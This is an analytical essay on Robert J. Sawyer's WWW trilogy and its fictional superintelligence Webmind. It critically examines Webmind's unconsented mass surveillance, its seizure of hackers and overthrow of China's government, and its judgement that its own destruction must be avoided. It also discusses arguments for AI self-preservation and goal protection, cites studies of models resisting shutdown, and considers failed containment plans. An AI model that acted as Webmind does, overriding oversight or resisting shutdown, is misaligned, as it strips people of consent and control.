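# Robert J. Sawyer's "Wonder" and Webmind, a Benevolent Superintelligence

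## The trilogy and the origin of Webmind

*Wonder* (2011) is a science-fiction novel by the Canadian writer Robert J. Sawyer. It is the last book in the WWW trilogy, after *Wake* (2009) and *Watch* (2010). The trilogy is about Webmind, a conscious mind that comes into being by accident on the internet and soon outgrows its human teachers. Webmind is a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most stories about such minds end badly for people, but Webmind works openly for human wellbeing while governments try to destroy it.

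Sawyer, born in Ottawa in 1960, is one of the two or three most prominent Canadian science fiction writers, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Sawyer, Robert J*. He won the Nebula Award for *The Terminal Experiment* (1995) and the Hugo Award for *Hominids* (2002), and his novel *Flashforward* became a television series. According to the same entry, much of his later work succeeds best as a series of strongly argued thought experiments, which is a fair description of the WWW books.

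The magazine *Analog* serialised *Wake* from November 2008 to March 2009, just before the book came out. *Watch* followed in April 2010 and *Wonder* in April 2011. The three volumes won the Aurora Award, Canada's science-fiction prize, for best novel in successive years from 2010 to 2012 (Quill & Quire, 2012). The story is set in the autumn of 2012, only one to three years ahead of its first readers, and nearly all of it happens within a few weeks. There is almost no gap between the volumes. SFScope's *How do you know it isn’t happening right now?* notes that *Watch* picks up moments after *Wake* stops.

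### The ideas the story draws on

Emergence is the appearance of a property in a complex system that nobody designed to have it. An ant colony, for example, finds short routes to food although no ant has a map. In the trilogy, the property is consciousness and the system is the internet. Arthur C. Clarke wrote about the telephone network becoming conscious more than forty years before Sawyer used the premise, according to an April 2011 essay in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine. The essay adds that scientists disagree about whether a mind could arise this way.

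The technological singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. The mathematician Vernor Vinge named the idea in 1983 and at first expected it to happen before 2030, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2045. Sawyer's date of 2012 was early by either estimate.

The best-known argument that the change will be fast comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that beats the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than its makers could, the better machine could design a better one still, and the chain would soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people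 need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often omit that condition when they repeat his conclusion.

Good's argument assumes without proof that each improvement leaves the next one within reach. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get smarter, progress slows. The argument also fits Webmind only loosely, since in *Wake* Webmind designs no successor and grows by reading and having a good teacher. Sawyer mostly takes the speed of change from the singularity writers, with a mind that goes from counting to three to outclassing everyone in a matter of days.

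Around 2011, the effort to make such a mind safe was usually called Friendly AI. The term meant both AI built so that its goals are good for humans and the problem of building it. The danger is mostly that a machine will do harm by doing what its makers asked, and less that it will be malicious. The Lifeboat Foundation, a small charity that was then raising money for this work and had Sawyer on two of its advisory boards, gave the example of a computer that eradicates malaria by eliminating all mammals. The Walrus pairs this with an older example, Jack Williamson's fictional robots, which have orders to guard people from harm and more or less imprison them because ordinary life is full of risks. Webmind presents a different difficulty, because nobody built it and so nobody had the chance to choose its goals.

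Film and television had by then settled on a few outcomes for humanity. The machines exterminate us (*The Terminator*), enslave us (*The Matrix*) or absorb us, as the Borg do in *Star Trek*. Sawyer wrote the trilogy against all three. In *Watch* (2010), Caitlin Decter, the teenager who discovers Webmind, assures her parents that it is harmless, and her mother answers by citing *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Caitlin objects that those are just movies and that her mother can't know things will turn out that way. Her mother replies that Caitlin can't know they won't.

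### How Webmind arises

In *Wake in major computing publication*, Sawyer (2009) said he had worked very hard to find "a plausible scenario" for the Web gaining consciousness. He summarised the result in Webmind's voice in a one-page piece for Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the main American computing society. The mechanism has four steps, which become progressively less solid.

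Webmind begins with packets, the small blocks of data that travel across the internet from router to router. Each packet carries a number called its time-to-live. Every router subtracts one from this number and discards the packet when it reaches zero, so that a packet caught in a loop can't circle forever. Real packets work this way, but Sawyer imagines billions of mutant packets whose counters never reach zero. A wrong number in the counter would not be enough to produce one, because the next router would go on subtracting, so the fault would have to recur at every hop, indefinitely.

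A packet that never expires keeps hopping, so its hop count alternates between odd and even. If odd is read as 1 and even as 0, the packet behaves like a bit in a computer's memory. Logos con carne's *Sawyer*, a blog post on the trilogy, instead locates the flip in the packet's checksum, a number that routers use to detect damage, but the packet still switches between two states.

The third step is to treat the flipping packets as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have one of a few possible states and all change together in discrete steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. The most famous example is John Conway's Game of Life, popularised in 1970, which Prolific Living mentions in connection with *Wake*. In Conway's game, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes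 to life if exactly three are. These two rules produce patterns that move, collide and build other patterns, and mathematicians have proved that on a large enough grid they can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. So if a mind is a kind of computation, a field of flipping bits could in principle run one.

But an automaton needs a rule, and the scenario doesn't explain how the packets could follow one. Stray packets have no fixed neighbours, and nothing in the way routers work makes one packet's count depend on the counts of others. Sawyer seems aware of this, since early in *Watch* Webmind remarks that neither it nor its human friends yet know what rule its cells follow.

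The last step, from computation to consciousness, is speculative in the novels because it is speculative everywhere else. In the magazine piece, Webmind likens its origin to a proposal that human consciousness arises in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside the brain's cells. The proposal is real, though few neuroscientists accept it.

In the story, the automaton must also be split before it becomes self-aware. The Chinese government decides to kill 10,000 peasants to contain an outbreak of bird flu, and cuts the country's internet off from the rest of the world so that its citizens will not hear foreign reactions. This also splits the half-formed mind in two. Hackers open small holes in the firewall, through which each half encounters something other than itself. According to Sawyer's *Novel Synopsis* (2009) of *Wake*, this is how the entity realises that it exists. It then learns to tell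 past from future and to count to three, and when Beijing restores the connection, the halves merge into one much smarter mind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces the device to the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued in a much-disputed 1976 book that human consciousness began with the breakdown of an earlier, two-part mind.

Caitlin is fifteen, gifted at mathematics and blind from birth because her retinas encode what they receive in a form her brain can't decode. Masayuki Kuroda, an information theorist in Tokyo, puts an implant behind her left eye. It sends the garbled signal to a pocket computer she names the eyePod, which corrects the signal, returns it and copies it to Kuroda's servers. At first she sees nothing, but when the device starts receiving data from the Web, she sees the Web, with sites as circles and links as lines. Kuroda's explanation is that her unused visual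 cortex had long ago taken over the task of navigating online. Retinal implants exist, and researchers have found that the visual cortex of people born blind does take on other tasks, but Sawyer invented the ability to see hyperlinks.

Webmind learns about itself and the physical world through Caitlin's implant. While searching for connections, it comes across the eyePod's data stream. Caitlin is looking at the Web, so Webmind sees itself from outside. Later, when she begins to see the physical world, Webmind watches through the same eye and discovers that this world exists. It sees her face when she looks in a mirror and tries to send her the picture. When she practises the alphabet on a children's website, it assumes the lessons are for its benefit.

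The implant also lets people find Webmind. Behind the circles and lines, Caitlin notices a shimmering grid of tiny cells turning black and white, and Kuroda suspects a cellular automaton. The characters test the grid with two real techniques. A Zipf plot ranks the elements of a signal by how often they occur, and the grid shows the same characteristic fall in frequency with rank as human languages. Shannon entropy measures the complexity of the information, roughly by how far back in a signal one can look and still get help predicting what comes next. English scores at the eighth or ninth order. Caitlin's father finds second-order entropy in the grid, and her own later tests give the third order, then the fourth, and eventually 16.4. The characters take the last figure to mean about twice human sophistication. That interpretation is the novel's own, since a high score shows only that a signal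 has long-range structure and can't establish whether anyone is thinking.

### From *Wake* to the end of *Watch*

Caitlin models herself on Annie Sullivan, who taught language to the deaf and blind Helen Keller. She teaches the entity that words stand for things, then leads it to Cyc, a database of common-sense facts ("birds can usually fly"), an online dictionary, Wikipedia and the public-domain books of Project Gutenberg. After absorbing them all, it writes to her by instant messenger on the eve of her sixteenth birthday, in English learned largely from old novels. It has found no record of a mind like its own, and asks her who it is. She shows it a photograph of Earth from space, the one small world they share, and it names itself Webmind.

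Two subplots run alongside the main story and return in *Wonder*. Hobo, a chimpanzee-bonobo hybrid who uses sign language at a research institute near San Diego, paints the first known portrait by an ape while the zoo that owns him goes to court to get him back and sterilise him. Sinanthropus is the online name of Wong Wai-Jeng, a young Chinese dissident who gets word of the killings past the firewall and is in police custody by the end of *Wake*. Sawyer likes to mix the real with the invented, and his *Book Club Guide* to *Wake* identifies the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cellular-automaton theorist Stephen Wolfram as real and Hobo's institute as fictional.

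*Watch* starts with Caitlin telling her parents about Webmind. Her mother, an economist who specialises in game theory, suspects an internet predator. Her father, a physicist, runs tests. He types a message with the letters inside each word scrambled, which most people can read easily but Webmind can't read at all. Then he sends a tangle of "I knew that she knew that you knew" that a person would need a diagram to follow, and Webmind answers at once. The results persuade him because a human would have passed the first test and failed the second.

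At this stage Webmind is far from all-powerful. It can read text but can't make sense of pictures until Kuroda writes converters that turn them into the format Caitlin's eye uses. It then learns Japanese out of courtesy to him. When it tries to hold a dozen or so websites in mind at once, it mixes up their facts, attributing civil disobedience to pandas, for example, and loses its sense of self. Good's argument suggests a smoother rise in intelligence than this.

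By then WATCH, a fictional branch of the National Security Agency that monitors the internet for threats, has noticed Webmind through Caitlin's visual data and then her chat logs. An Air Force adviser, Colonel Peyton Hume, invokes the Pandora Protocol, a standing policy that calls for Webmind's destruction. But the analysts cannot trace Webmind to any machine, and Hume admits that the internet has no single off switch.

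Webmind later reveals its existence to everyone in the world by email. It eliminates spam as a token of goodwill, though it knows that its own message is the largest bulk mailing in history. It also pledges to increase the net happiness of the human race. The security agency attacks anyway, but Webmind, the Decters and their friends defeat the attempt. *Watch* ends with Webmind disagreeing with George Orwell. It reflects that genocide, rape and child abuse depended on dark corners where nobody was looking, and that somebody will always be looking from now on.

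## What Webmind does in public, and who opposes it

When *Wonder* opens, Webmind is famous and widely liked, and it has already survived one American attempt to kill it. Its intentions are good throughout, but its actions differ in whether anyone agreed to them and whether anyone could have stopped or reversed them.

### Cures, advice and cameras

Webmind's medical work starts when a man who believes it is God begs it to save his wife, who is dying of cancer. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, Webmind tells him that it isn't God, then compares everything available on cancer until it has worked out several cures. It explains them in a very long document, posts this online and sends links to anyone who could use it. All of this takes just over six minutes. *WWW* (2012), a blog review of the novel, calls the cures "very promising". They could hardly be called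 more than that at this stage, because only trials in patients can show that a treatment works.

Only one man asked for this, but it is the easiest of Webmind's acts to defend. Doctors were free to test the document, use it or ignore it, although nobody could take it back once it was online. Webmind's personal advice is similar, since people choose to write and can stop when they like. But Webmind will chat with anyone who writes and can hold millions of conversations at once, and a confidant to millions has an influence that none of them can see from their own conversation. *Wonder a work of moral complexity* (2011) compares Webmind to the newspaper advice columnist Dear Abby, and adds that it has also started working on AIDS.

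Webmind also designs a device, based on Caitlin's implant, that does the work of a damaged spinal cord. It is called the BackBerry, a pun to match her eyePod. Kuroda adapts the technology for Sinanthropus, the dissident blogger from *Wake*, who is now paraplegic. It restores the use of his legs, and he becomes a friend to Webmind inside China.

Webmind's surveillance is harder to defend. It can see through any camera with an internet connection, and it uses this ability only to help people. It is vigilant because of what happened in *Watch*, when it saw a girl named Hannah Stark kill herself on a webcam while strangers urged her on. It did nothing because it thought interfering would go against her wishes. After its human friends explained what it should have done, it vowed never to let this happen again, and it has since steered other people away from suicide. In *Wonder*, the same surveillance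 defeats a bully who has been threatening Caitlin's boyfriend, Matt. A Polish reader on Goodreads' *Wonder* page enjoyed this scene but doubted the principle behind it. The reader argued that being watched restrains a bully only if he and the people around him care, and that online attention can just as easily turn into a wave of hatred.

Nobody consented to this surveillance, and people can avoid it only by keeping away from connected cameras. No court or parliament has a say in what Webmind does with what it sees, so the only safeguard is its own restraint. Caitlin is comfortable enough with this to call Webmind "Big Brother" affectionately. Webmind had likewise decided alone that people would be better off without spam, and removed it.

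### The Pandora Protocol

The American case against Webmind doesn't depend on it having done anything wrong. The Pandora Protocol, which The Walrus quotes, states that an emergent AI will likely grow more sophisticated from one moment to the next, and so may soon be impossible to contain. Unless people can cut it off completely and at once, which may give them time to think, "terminating the intelligence is the only safe option". Logos con carne describes a slightly softer version, which requires at least an easily reached off switch that the AI can't tamper with, something Webmind lacks.

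This argument is better than its place in the story might suggest. It assumes only that people can't tell whether the AI is hostile, and that they will soon lose the power to act on whatever they learn. Good behaviour doesn't settle the matter, because a hostile AI that feared an attack would have reason to behave well until attacks could no longer hurt it. So the protocol's supporters aren't simply being stubborn when they don't change their minds after Webmind cures cancer.

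The argument has two weak points. It leaves out what people would lose by destroying a friendly mind, which is as irreversible as sparing a hostile one. It also depends on the attack succeeding. By the start of *Wonder* the Americans have tried once and failed, and Webmind now knows they want it dead and has learned something about how they might try to kill it.

### Hume acts alone

Colonel Peyton Hume helped write the protocol, and The Sheaf, a student newspaper in Saskatchewan, names him as responsible for that first attack. In *Wonder* he presses for another while there is still time. He defends a preemptive strike by comparing the situation with the Chinese government's response to bird flu in *Wake*. In both cases, someone accepts a definite loss now to prevent a much larger one that may never come. But the Chinese response was a massacre, which the government itself tried to hide.

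The president, an unnamed Democrat plainly modelled on Barack Obama, is in the middle of the autumn 2012 election campaign. He hesitates but eventually tells Hume to stand down. Hume carries on anyway, hiring hackers around the Washington area to trap and destroy the stray packets that Webmind is made of.

From then on, Hume acts without authorisation and answers to nobody, the same fault he finds in Webmind. If his plan had worked, one officer would have made a permanent decision for everyone on Earth, against the orders of the only elected person involved.

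Reviewers disagree about whether this makes Hume a villain. *Review Excerpts*, a page on Sawyer's website, quotes the Calgary Herald calling Hume the trilogy's first villain, and AE, a Canadian science-fiction magazine, saying that the trilogy has no villains. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests a less noble motive for the American military as a whole, which may fear that a mind like Webmind would make it obsolete.

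Then the hackers start to disappear. *Posthuman in Waterloo*, a 2013 review in *Canadian Literature*, says this happens around the world, and Sci-Fi Bulletin's review of *Wonder* mentions blood at the scene of one disappearance. The publisher's description, on 49th Shelf, asks whether Webmind is killing the hackers before they can attack, a question that remains important for the rest of the book. Hume's suspicion is reasonable for much of the novel, because Webmind has a motive and, with its access to cameras and messages, probably the means to find them.

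### The speech at the United Nations

While Hume works in secret, Webmind and its allies argue its case publicly. Caitlin, now a reluctant celebrity, travels around Canada and the United States for television appearances, including an interview with Jon Stewart on *The Daily Show*. Webmind addresses the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that it has no reason to compete with people because it was born among data, which people can share without losing any.

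Webmind has no body, so it needs some way to appear on a stage. Sci-Fi Bulletin's reviewer says that the 1970s television series *Buck Rogers in the 25th Century* inspired the staging, and counts it among the most striking images in the novel. The best-known talking computer in that series, Dr. Theopolis, is a disc with a face of lights that often hangs around the neck of a small robot. The image is comic and much less threatening than a voice coming from everywhere at once.

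Hobo, the chimpanzee-bonobo hybrid, also gives a speech at the UN. The zoo that owns him still wants to sterilise him, and he demands the right to decide his own future. Switzer (2012), in a review titled *Wonder*, notes that Hobo and Webmind are both under threat and both appeal to the public. Nobody planned for either of them to exist, and other people claim the right to decide what happens to them. The speech requires considerable suspension of disbelief, because real apes have learned many signs but mostly produce short requests, and researchers still argue over whether any ape has used grammar.

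The UN speech is the least coercive thing Webmind does in the book. Webmind gives its reasons publicly to delegates from nearly every government, and they can disagree or do nothing.

### China cuts the network

The Chinese government has its own plan to eliminate Webmind. China's president believes that democracy threatens his country and doesn't really exist anywhere. He decides to get rid of outside influence by cutting the country's internet off from the rest of the world again, this time permanently.

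Sinanthropus has a part in this plan, which Kuroda doesn't know when he helps him to walk. Sinanthropus is now on the authorities' side, but he once opened holes in their firewall and owes the use of his legs to Webmind, which they want to destroy. The reviewer in *WWW* says that Webmind showed foresight in winning him over and that the alliance proves useful later. Webmind may well have wanted to help him for his own sake, but it was also recruiting him. A patient in his position can consent to treatment without knowing everything the person offering it hopes to gain.

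In *Wake*, the same kind of cut helped Webmind become conscious. This time it breaks off part of a fully formed mind. The smaller part, sealed inside China, immediately turns malicious and starts driving people to suicide. Sci-Fi Bulletin's reviewer likens the episode to "The Enemy Within", a *Star Trek* story in which an accident splits Captain Kirk into a gentle man and a savage one.

Accounts of the fragment's motive differ. TV Tropes says that it is enraged at being wounded and wants revenge on humanity. *[Book review] WWW*, a blog review that tells the ending, describes it as having no morals or emotions and acting out of something like detached curiosity. On both accounts, Webmind's kindness depends on its remaining whole, but a vengeful fragment would mean that Webmind is capable of hatred, while a curious one would mean that it can lose its concern for people and remain intelligent.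 The second account fits better with Hannah Stark's death, which Webmind watched without malice and without helping.

Caitlin breaks through the firewall. She needs to move faster in her view of the Web, so Matt pushes her down the street in an office chair to give her the sensation of speed. One Goodreads reader called the scene very silly, and another objected that seeing a firewall shouldn't give her any power over it. After the two parts of Webmind rejoin, it learns what the smaller part did, is horrified, and vows to make amends.

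Beijing could reverse the cut, and Caitlin did it for them, but nobody could bring back the people who had died. Webmind did not choose to be split, but it is accountable for what happened afterwards. The Polish reader's account is damning because it says the split and its victims remain a secret. Keeping them secret is a strange decision for a mind whose great hope for humanity is an end to dark corners.

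The episode also provides an argument for leaving Webmind alone. Killing it would take time, and as it broke down it might go mad and do terrible damage. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it exposes a real flaw in the Pandora Protocol, whose preferred first step is isolation. China tried a version of that and created something worse. But if the argument is right, people can no longer safely switch Webmind off, which is the situation the protocol was meant to prevent.

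### The government falls

Webmind then overthrows the Chinese government with the help of a group of hackers. The president and the Communist Party have to give up power, and China becomes a democracy. The government barely resists. According to *[Book review] WWW*, one character reasons that communism was probably doomed anyway, so fighting is pointless. Readers on Goodreads describe what follows as a kind of internet democracy, in which people make decisions themselves instead of leaving them to a government.

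This is the largest thing Webmind does, and it has the weakest claim to consent. China had more than 1.3 billion people in 2012, and they never got to vote on whether to have a revolution that autumn. Many of them might have said yes, and Sinanthropus had risked his freedom for something like it. But Webmind and a handful of programmers made the decision, and the government couldn't stop them. It is less clear whether anyone could undo it. If power really has passed to the people, they could in principle vote the Party back in, which would make this revolution easier to reverse than most. *[Book review] WWW* points out, though, that no institutions are in place to support a sudden democracy, and that the upheaval would be hard on ordinary people even if they wanted the change. Even if they later voted the Party back in, they would still have lived through months or years of disorder.

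Webmind's motives are mixed as well. The Polish reader argues that it acts largely in its own interest, since China has the determination and the ability to hurt it. The US government has also tried to kill Webmind, yet Webmind doesn't interfere in the American election. The novel can justify this difference on the grounds that Americans can already remove their government and the Chinese can't, but the government Webmind topples is still the one that has just injured it.

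### The missing hackers and Hume's change of mind

Readers learn what Webmind has been doing from Hume's point of view. When he is captured, he assumes that Webmind means to kill him. Webmind replies with the familiar line that begins "If I wanted you dead", which is a fair point because it has had plenty of chances to kill him.

The vanished hackers are almost certainly the ones who help to bring down the Chinese government. That would explain why the mystery is solved during the revolution, and why one Goodreads reader wrote of the "pleasant surprise" that followed the disappearances. If so, Webmind hired the people Hume was trying to recruit rather than murdering them, which deprived Hume of their help and gave Webmind a workforce. The blood at one scene makes it hard to believe that all of them joined willingly, and Hume, at least, is a captive.

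Hume finally changes his mind when the Chinese government falls. According to TV Tropes, even he can no longer deny the evidence of Webmind's benevolence. But the same event bears out his warning that an emergent AI would soon be too powerful for anyone to constrain, since Webmind has removed the government of the most populous country on Earth more or less without a fight. Hume changes his mind only about what Webmind will do with its power, and by then his opinion can no longer make any difference.

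### Five billion years later

The epilogue jumps about five billion years ahead, when the Sun is about to become a red giant and swallow the Earth. This roughly matches astronomers' estimates. Humanity has split into many species and spread to thousands of stars, and other machine minds have gone along to help. Webmind is the last consciousness left on Earth. It still remembers its first days and sends its final words to humanity's descendants.

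Webmind has to stay behind. As Logos con carne explains, it can copy its intelligence to its offspring, but its consciousness is tied to the physical network, much as a person's is to a brain. Nobody could switch Webmind off in 2012, but it eventually dies, without having sacrificed anyone to save itself.

Some readers found the epilogue, set five billion years later, hard to accept. One on Goodreads asked how the generators and routers could still be running with the humans long gone. The question is fair because in 2012 Webmind needs people to keep the power on, and would die in a collapse that humanity could survive. By the epilogue somebody or something else must be doing that work, so at some point Webmind stopped depending on the people around it but continued to treat them well.

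## Webmind's goal and the arguments for its benevolence

Webmind gets its goal from Caitlin. In *Watch*, when she learns that it looked on while Hannah Stark killed herself, she tells it to step in whenever it can make things better. It asks her to define "better". *Through a glass, brightly* (Matthews, 2014), a paper on ethics in Sawyer's fiction, quotes her cautious answer. Webmind should act if this makes one person happier and "doesn't make anyone else unhappy", and it should stay out of zero-sum situations, in which one party's gain is always another's equal loss. A couple of pages later she offers a grander formula, "the net happiness of the human race", which Webmind adopts and announces to the world.

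### What "net happiness" permits

Caitlin's cautious rule allows only what economists call Pareto improvements, changes that benefit somebody and harm nobody. To follow the grander rule, Webmind has to subtract everyone's losses from everyone's gains and see whether anything is left. Suppose a change would give a million people one unit of happiness each and take 100 units from each of a thousand others. The gains come to 1,000,000 units and the losses to 100,000, so net happiness rises by 900,000. The cautious rule forbids this change, but the grander rule favors it, and would do so as long as each of the thousand lost fewer than 1,000 units. The total is the same whether or not those people agreed, and whether or not they were already the unhappiest people alive.

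The formula has other gaps. Nobody knows how to measure happiness in units that mean the same for different people. A superintelligence could also raise the total by increasing the population or by keeping everyone contented with a drug, and few of us would want it to do either without asking. The formula counts only human happiness, which excludes Hobo the ape and Webmind itself.

Sawyer mostly avoids the problem by giving Webmind good deeds that harm few people. A cure for cancer passes both of Caitlin's rules. The overthrow of the Chinese government passes only the net rule, at best, because many people stood to lose by it, but the government gives way so easily that readers hardly see who they are. The trilogy comes closest to weighing some people's happiness against others' in the massacre in *Wake*. If the bird flu would have killed a million people, killing 10,000 peasants to contain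 it probably increases net happiness. Sawyer clearly regards the massacre as a crime, but he leaves it to Colonel Hume to defend this reasoning and never seems to treat it as an objection to Webmind's own goal.

Robinson (2014), in *Games, Minds, and Sci-Fi*, credits Webmind with "a Kantian ethical system", which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means to someone else's ends, and this rule would protect the thousand losers however large the total gain. Sawyer told DiChario, in the *Philosophy Now* interview *Robert J. Sawyer*, that Kant is probably the biggest influence on him. Webmind often behaves as if it accepted such a limit, for example when it reasons with the United Nations. But the goal it announced doesn't include one, and in *Wonder* it still describes itself as committed to "maximizing the net happiness of the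 human race".

### A mind that never evolved

Sawyer's most insistent explanation for Webmind's kindness is that it didn't evolve. The Walrus reads the first two volumes as one long argument for this point. Natural selection favored animals that fought over territory and food, and people inherited that tendency. Webmind arose by accident on the internet and so, as it reflects at the end of *Watch*, avoided "the cold logic of genes". The Lifeboat Foundation had published much the same analysis, arguing that aggression, jealousy and even the drive for self-preservation come from evolution, and that an AI would lack them unless somebody programmed them in. In the interview with DiChario, Sawyer went further, suggesting that if selfish genes stop us from wanting others to do well unless we benefit, a consciousness without that history might be capable of real altruism. He claimed only that people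 might survive the arrival of such a mind.

But evolution also produced parental love, sympathy and guilt, and a mind that didn't inherit our bad traits didn't inherit these either. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, compares artificial minds with aliens. An alien from a social species would probably share some of our motives, because it evolved too, and might be loyal to its group or care about its reputation. An artificial mind needn't care about any of that. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might want only to calculate more digits of pi.

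Caitlin more or less concedes this. She tells Webmind that it has no "inertia" from natural selection and can therefore choose what to value. But if it can choose anything, its lack of an evolutionary past is no reason to expect it to choose human happiness. A mind with no values would also have nothing to base the choice on. Webmind chooses human happiness because a girl it trusts suggests it. That makes a good scene, but it means that much depended on who found Webmind first.

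An agent can have a reason to survive without having an instinct for it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued this in 2008 with the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If somebody turns the robot off, it can't play any more games, so it will try to prevent that. Omohundro (2009) emphasises in *AGI-08 Talk* that the argument doesn't depend on what the goal is or how the system was built. More energy and matter are also useful for almost any goal, so the robot would try to acquire those too, regardless of whom it hurt. Bostrom's more careful version requires that the goal extend some way into the future and that the agent expect to be able to advance it by continuing to exist. Such an agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a future self with different aims would no longer work for the present ones.

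All of this applies to Webmind, whose goal extends as far into the future as humanity does. The more happiness it expects to create, the more harm to its attackers it could justify. It would even have a reason to resist Caitlin if she decided that her cautious rule had been right after all. A decent reply is that Webmind wants to survive only for the sake of human happiness, so it should be willing to die whenever people would be better off without it, as the chess robot never would be. But Webmind itself would judge whether people would be better off, and in *Wonder* it concludes that its slow destruction would be a disaster for the whole world.

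*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's argument altogether. It objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. The program has no concept of being unplugged, so it can't object to it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it doesn't apply to Webmind, which has read everything on the Web and knows who is trying to kill it.

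Researchers have since looked for such behaviour in real AI models, which learned from human writing but did not evolve. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found self-preserving or similar shortcuts in 5.1% of their tests of ten models, most often where the models couldn't finish a task any other way. When Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, told seven models to stop in the middle of a task, between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the setting, and some cited unfinished work. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged the evidence for self-preservation in models up to mid-2025 only "weakly plausible", largely because the test settings were artificial. The behaviour seems uncommon, but it can occur without evolution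 or deliberate programming.

Webmind had no ancestors, but it too learned from human writing, and evolved creatures wrote all of it. So it could have picked up our vices. Sawyer's own plot suggests that it could feel resentment. In a passage from *Wonder* that Matthews quotes, Webmind tries to explain why the part of it that China cut off turned cruel. Webmind had been kind to people, and some of them had responded with suspicion and attempts to harm it. The main part of Webmind had overlooked this, but perhaps the smaller part couldn't.

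### The loaf and the file

Webmind makes a different argument in its speech to the UN General Assembly, which the blog review *WWW* quotes. It says that people come from "a zero-sum world", where one person has food or land at another's expense, while it comes from "the realm of data", where a million people can have the same document at once. Webmind has never needed to take anything from anyone, so it has no reason to start.

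If two hungry people share a loaf of ten slices and one eats six, the other gets four. Any extra slice for one is a slice less for the other. But if one person sends the other a copy of a file, both have the whole file, and the sender has lost only a moment's time. A million more copies would take hardly any resources.

This matters to Sawyer because zero-sum thinking can lead people to destroy their opponents. Robinson explains that in a zero-sum contest, maximising your own payoff is the same as minimising your opponent's. The villain of Sawyer's earlier Neanderthal trilogy is a game theorist who sees relations with the peaceful Neanderthals this way and concludes that he should wipe them out. Caitlin's mother is also a game theorist, but she is more interested in games that both players can win.

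Files are abundant, but Webmind is a process running on routers and cables that use electricity, and a router busy with one packet makes the next one wait. Stray packets may use few resources, but a mind that wanted to think faster or protect itself with backups would want more hardware, and Bostrom argues that there is no obvious point at which it would have enough. Control is even scarcer, because the Chinese government and Webmind can't both have the final say over whether the country is cut off from the rest of the internet. Most of the conflict in *Wonder* is about this kind of control, and hardly any of it is about data.

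Even data can lose value when shared. A password is useless once a million people know it, and Webmind's advantage over the governments that want to destroy it depends partly on knowing things they don't. The speech's argument also requires more than abundance, which removes one motive for hurting people but doesn't supply a motive for helping them. The blogger behind *WWW* found the speech interesting but still gave even odds on whether a mind that arose this way would be malicious or benevolent, adding that it might just be "lawful neutral", a role-playing game term for a character who follows rules without siding with good or evil.

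The speech is also hard to reconcile with Caitlin's claim in *Watch* that Webmind was free to choose its values because its origins hadn't fixed them. At the UN, Webmind attributes its good nature to its origins. If its origins shaped its character, growing up among people's quarrels, scams and war plans should have shaped it too.

### Needing people

Webmind also depends on us to maintain the network and provide creativity. According to Logos con carne, it has no creativity of its own and finds ours the only truly interesting thing in existence, because everything else is just physics. Webmind would therefore be foolish to kill us.

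Even if Webmind depends on us, mistreating us wouldn't necessarily be foolish. A farmer who depends on cows keeps them alive but doesn't set them free. Webmind needs enough technicians to keep the power on and perhaps enough artists to keep it entertained, and it could have both without making seven billion people happy.

Webmind's dependence on people could also end, once machines can maintain the network without human help. In the conclusion of his paper, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi and behaves very well because helping people is the best way to get more digits. If the situation changed so that it could calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had stayed the same. By the epilogue, Webmind no longer needs people to maintain the network and is still kind, so within the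 story its kindness can't depend on needing engineers and must come from what it values for its own sake.

The need for creativity might last longer. If Webmind enjoys human inventiveness for its own sake, it will keep wanting people around even when they are of no use to it. But unhappy people write novels too, so this still gives Webmind no reason to make anyone happy. It is also hard to believe that Webmind lacks creativity, since it has worked out cures for cancer and designed the BackBerry. If it did so only by calculating, then calculation can do most of the work people hoped they would be needed for.

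### Whether morality improves

Caitlin's mother believes that "morality improves as time goes by". The more experience people have of situations in which everyone can gain, the better they learn to tolerate each other and cooperate. Logos con carne calls this a "moral arrow" and suggests that Sawyer also links intelligence to morality. On this view, a superintelligence would be more moral than we are. Sawyer uses the idea of moral progress to unsettle readers as well as to reassure them. The Sci-Fi Bulletin review, in *Review Excerpts*, says that *Wonder* discusses whether future generations will regard our attitude to abortion the way we regard slave-owners.

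The *WWW* blogger, a self-described Calvinist at heart, granted that Western civilisation has improved in some ways but was unconvinced, given the brutality and misery still in the world. Even if morality does improve with time, the trend is weak evidence about Webmind. People were about as clever in 1800 as in 2000, so a rise in intelligence can't explain the end of legal slavery in that time. The process Caitlin's mother describes works between parties who need something from one another and will meet again. People learned to cooperate with their equals but have been much slower to extend this to animals, which can't bargain with them. A superintelligence might relate to us in the same way.

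If the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't safely infer that a mind is good from the fact that it is intelligent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, and such skill will serve any end. He argues that even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them to act, a mind could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. His argument doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act and that some desire has to come first.

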